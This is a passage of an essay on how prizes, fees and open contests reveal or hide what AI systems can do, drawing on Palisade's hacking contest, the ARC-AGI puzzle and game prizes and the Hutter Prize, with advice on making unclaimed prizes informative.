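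Palisade had also invited nine startups that sell AI for security testing, expecting them to want to advertise that their agents beat most people. None accepted, and most didn't reply. Petrov and Volkov suspect that these firms either serve a few customers who don't need public proof or build their reputation in other ways, such as by finding flaws for rewards. If each firm had even a 30% chance of accepting, there was only a 4% chance that none would.

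These nine companies ignored an easy opportunity to show off their products. That weakens the common argument that a company with a capable product would demonstrate it, and is a reason to set *a* well below 0.9 when the only supposed motive is publicity. Their absence was also little evidence about their products, since the top-ranked AI agent, CAI, came from a startup that Palisade hadn't invited. Open entry worked better than invitations here, as four outside teams got in touch without an invitation and only two accepted one.

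### Money, attention and better models in the ARC puzzles

The ARC puzzles give a longer record of what prizes can achieve. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first set in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

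AI did much worse for years. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entry in a $20,000 contest in 2020 solved 20% of the private puzzles. After two more contests with $100,000 in prizes each, the record in early 2024 was only 33%. In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched a contest with over $1 million in prizes, including $600,000 for the first team to reach 85%. Entrants had to work without internet access, spend only about $10 on computing per entry and publish their code.

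Within days, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later took part in the dispute over capability overhang, reported solving about 50% of a sample of the public test puzzles. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) describes having GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle, then using those that reproduced the examples to choose an answer. ARC Prize later listed the method at 42% on the full public test set and 43% on a hidden set. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 9% and 5% on the same two sets.

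This took six days' work. Greenblatt started after a colleague, who had been discussing the puzzles with Dwarkesh Patel, said it must be possible to beat the record with language models. The prize wasn't his reason, and the entry wasn't eligible for it because it used a closed model and too much computing. But GPT-4o was only about a month old, so people hadn't had long to try it on the puzzles.

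Greenblatt's result prompted others to try. Jeremy Berman writes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* that Greenblatt's post raised the question of whether existing models might already be intelligent enough if people pushed them harder. Berman reached 53.6% on the hidden set with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14% with a plain prompt.

In the official contest, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% in five months. MindsAI, the team responsible, had held the record before the contest and gave up its prize rather than publish its code, so the prize money can't have been its main motive. The prize did help get the puzzles noticed. Chollet and colleagues knew of at least seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding that were working on them, and were surprised that startups had changed their plans to do so.

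Nobody reached 85%. Chollet and colleagues called this "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist" as of 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on the hidden set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. At the prices ARC Prize now uses, the second run cost $456,000, about three-quarters of the grand prize. As with the unclaimed 2025 prize, the lack of a winner was poor evidence of what people could achieve if they ignored the contest's limits.

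The same thing happened with the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for a perfect score. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winning entry in December scored 72.56% and that the $700,000 remains unclaimed. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which can't enter, had already scored 100% on another hidden set of these games, using the scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models.

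Scores on the standard scaffold help separate better models from better elicitation, since every developer's model gets the same plain setup. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, reports that the best model scored 0.5% when they came out in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2%. Most of that rise must have come from the models. Some of it may still reflect training aimed at the test, since developers can train models on similar games once they know what the games look like.

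Elicitation mattered too. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI investigated a low score for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with two settings that let the model keep its reasoning and condense long histories, as the adapted scaffold does.

| Comparison | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
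| GPT-4o on the original puzzles, public set | 9% | 42% | Six days' work and much more computing |
| OpenAI's o1-preview and then o3, original puzzles, hidden set | 18% | 76% | The model, more computing, and training on sample puzzles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | 13% | 38% | Two settings |
| GPT-5.5 and then GPT-6 Astra on the games, standard scaffold | 0.4% | 63% | Mainly the model |
| Best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2, 2025 and then 2026 | 24% | 91% | Better open models, more entrants and more money |

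The last row is the hardest to interpret. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest. ARC Prize had offered $2 million across its 2026 contests, and 8,466 teams entered the two software contests, compared with 1,455 in 2025. But open models had also improved. The 2025 winners used a model with 4 billion weights. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes fitting a model with 176 billion weights onto four modest chips, where it scored 87% on the public leaderboard. Frieder credits the combination of many design choices rather than any single one.

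Better models produced the largest gains overall, and a few days of attention from the right person raised a model's score by 25 to 40 points. The effect of money is harder to measure because nobody ran the same contest without a prize. Money seems to have helped mostly by getting people interested.

### Fees and prizes

A sponsor can offer a prize for success or pay a fee for the attempt. Suppose a serious attempt costs $20,000 and the prize is $100,000. A team sees a 48% chance that the task is feasible and, if it is, an 80% chance of succeeding. With no rivals, its expected winnings are about $38,000, so it enters. With two such teams working independently, expected winnings fall to about $23,000 each, which still covers the cost. With three, they fall to about $16,000 each, so one team should drop out. In this example, a prize five times the cost of an attempt supports only two serious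 attempts.

If the teams think the task is only 10% likely to be feasible, even a team without rivals expects just $8,000, so nobody enters. Outsiders may take the unclaimed prize as evidence that the task is impossible, but it is only evidence that the teams doubted it was feasible. Two fees of $20,000 would have bought both attempts whatever the teams believed. A team that gets paid either way has less reason to try hard, so the sponsor should add a bonus for success.

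Prizes are better than hiring when the sponsor doesn't know whom to hire. Palisade's contest attracted some people Palisade would not have thought to pay. ARC Prize now combines a large prize for a perfect score with smaller sums that somebody is certain to win, including $75,000 for entrants who publish their code partway through the contest. The smaller sums give people a reason to enter even if they doubt that anyone can reach 100%.

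### Making a failure informative

The sponsor should fix the budget in advance and publish it with the result. Running the test at two budgets also helps. In 2024 ARC Prize kept a second leaderboard that allowed about 1,000 times as much computing as the contest, and the best scores on the two were almost equal until o3 appeared. Extra computing had made little difference with the methods of the time, so a sponsor would have done better to look for a new method or model than to buy more computing.

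Funding several teams with different methods is better than giving all the money to one. The best entry in the 2020 ARC contest solved 20% of the puzzles, but the entries together solved 49%. By the end of 2024, a large combination of cheap contest entries scored 81%, while the best single entry had reached 55.5%. In both cases, the best team's score left out much of what the teams could do together.

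Running older models on the same tasks with the same budget, as FrontierMath Erdős did, helps show whether people had neglected a task or earlier models couldn't do it. Running older systems on a new test can also show whether it is harder than the last one. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the winning system of the 2024 contest scored 56% on the original puzzles but 2.5% on the new ones, and that o3 fell from 53% to 3%. A low score on the new puzzles therefore didn't mean a model was worse than its predecessors.

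Sponsors should publish failures as well as successes, with the number of attempts, the settings and the cost. Ideally, they should announce the attempt and its closing date beforehand, so that nobody can quietly drop a failure. But requiring entrants to publish their code can drive away the most capable ones, as it did with MindsAI. ARC Prize had good reason to require it, because it wants to promote open research. A sponsor who only wants to know whether a task is feasible needs a score that someone trustworthy has checked, and can let the team keep its method secret.

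The same arrangement also works for dangerous abilities. The sponsor can test the model on harmless stand-ins, such as hacking puzzles, or publish the outcome and the cost while showing the method only to people who can fix the weakness. Everyone should agree before the work starts on who decides what to withhold and for how long. If a sponsor always publishes failures but sometimes withholds successes, silence after the closing date suggests that the attempt succeeded. So if it would be dangerous for people even to know that an attempt succeeded, the sponsor shouldn't announce the attempt.

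### When a prize gives the wrong answer

Entrants may win points without the ability the sponsor wanted to test. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying people's moves, to show why scores on those games prove nothing. Their official leaderboard uses only hidden games.

Hidden tests can also become less reliable with repeated use. Four contests used the same 100 private ARC puzzles, and the organisers gave entrants about 10,000 scores on them. Each score revealed a little about which answers were right, so entrants could gradually fit their programs to those particular puzzles.

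A scaffold can also fit the examples too closely. In early tests of ARC-AGI-3, a scaffold that researchers had designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The first result shows that the model could play such a game with the right help, but a sponsor who wanted an agent for unfamiliar games would have learned more from the second. A good contest holds back some tasks that differ in kind from the published examples and uses them only for the final score.

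A prize can make a task look harder than it is if the prize is too small or its rules exclude the best systems. The Hutter Prize has both problems. Marcus Hutter set it up in 2006 to reward better compression of text from Wikipedia, and it now pays €5,000 for each 1% by which an entry beats the previous winner. At €100 an hour, that covers 50 hours of an engineer's time. The rules forbid graphics chips and count the program that unpacks the text as part of an entry's size, so nobody can usefully enter a large language model, which is often much bigger than the text.

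An AI agent could still help by inventing a better small compressor. But few people who could afford a serious attempt would make one for €5,000, so the fact that the October 2023 record still stands is weak evidence that AI agents can't beat it. A sponsor who wanted to know could pay two or three teams to run current agents on the problem for a fixed number of hours, and publish each team's best compressor even if none set a record.
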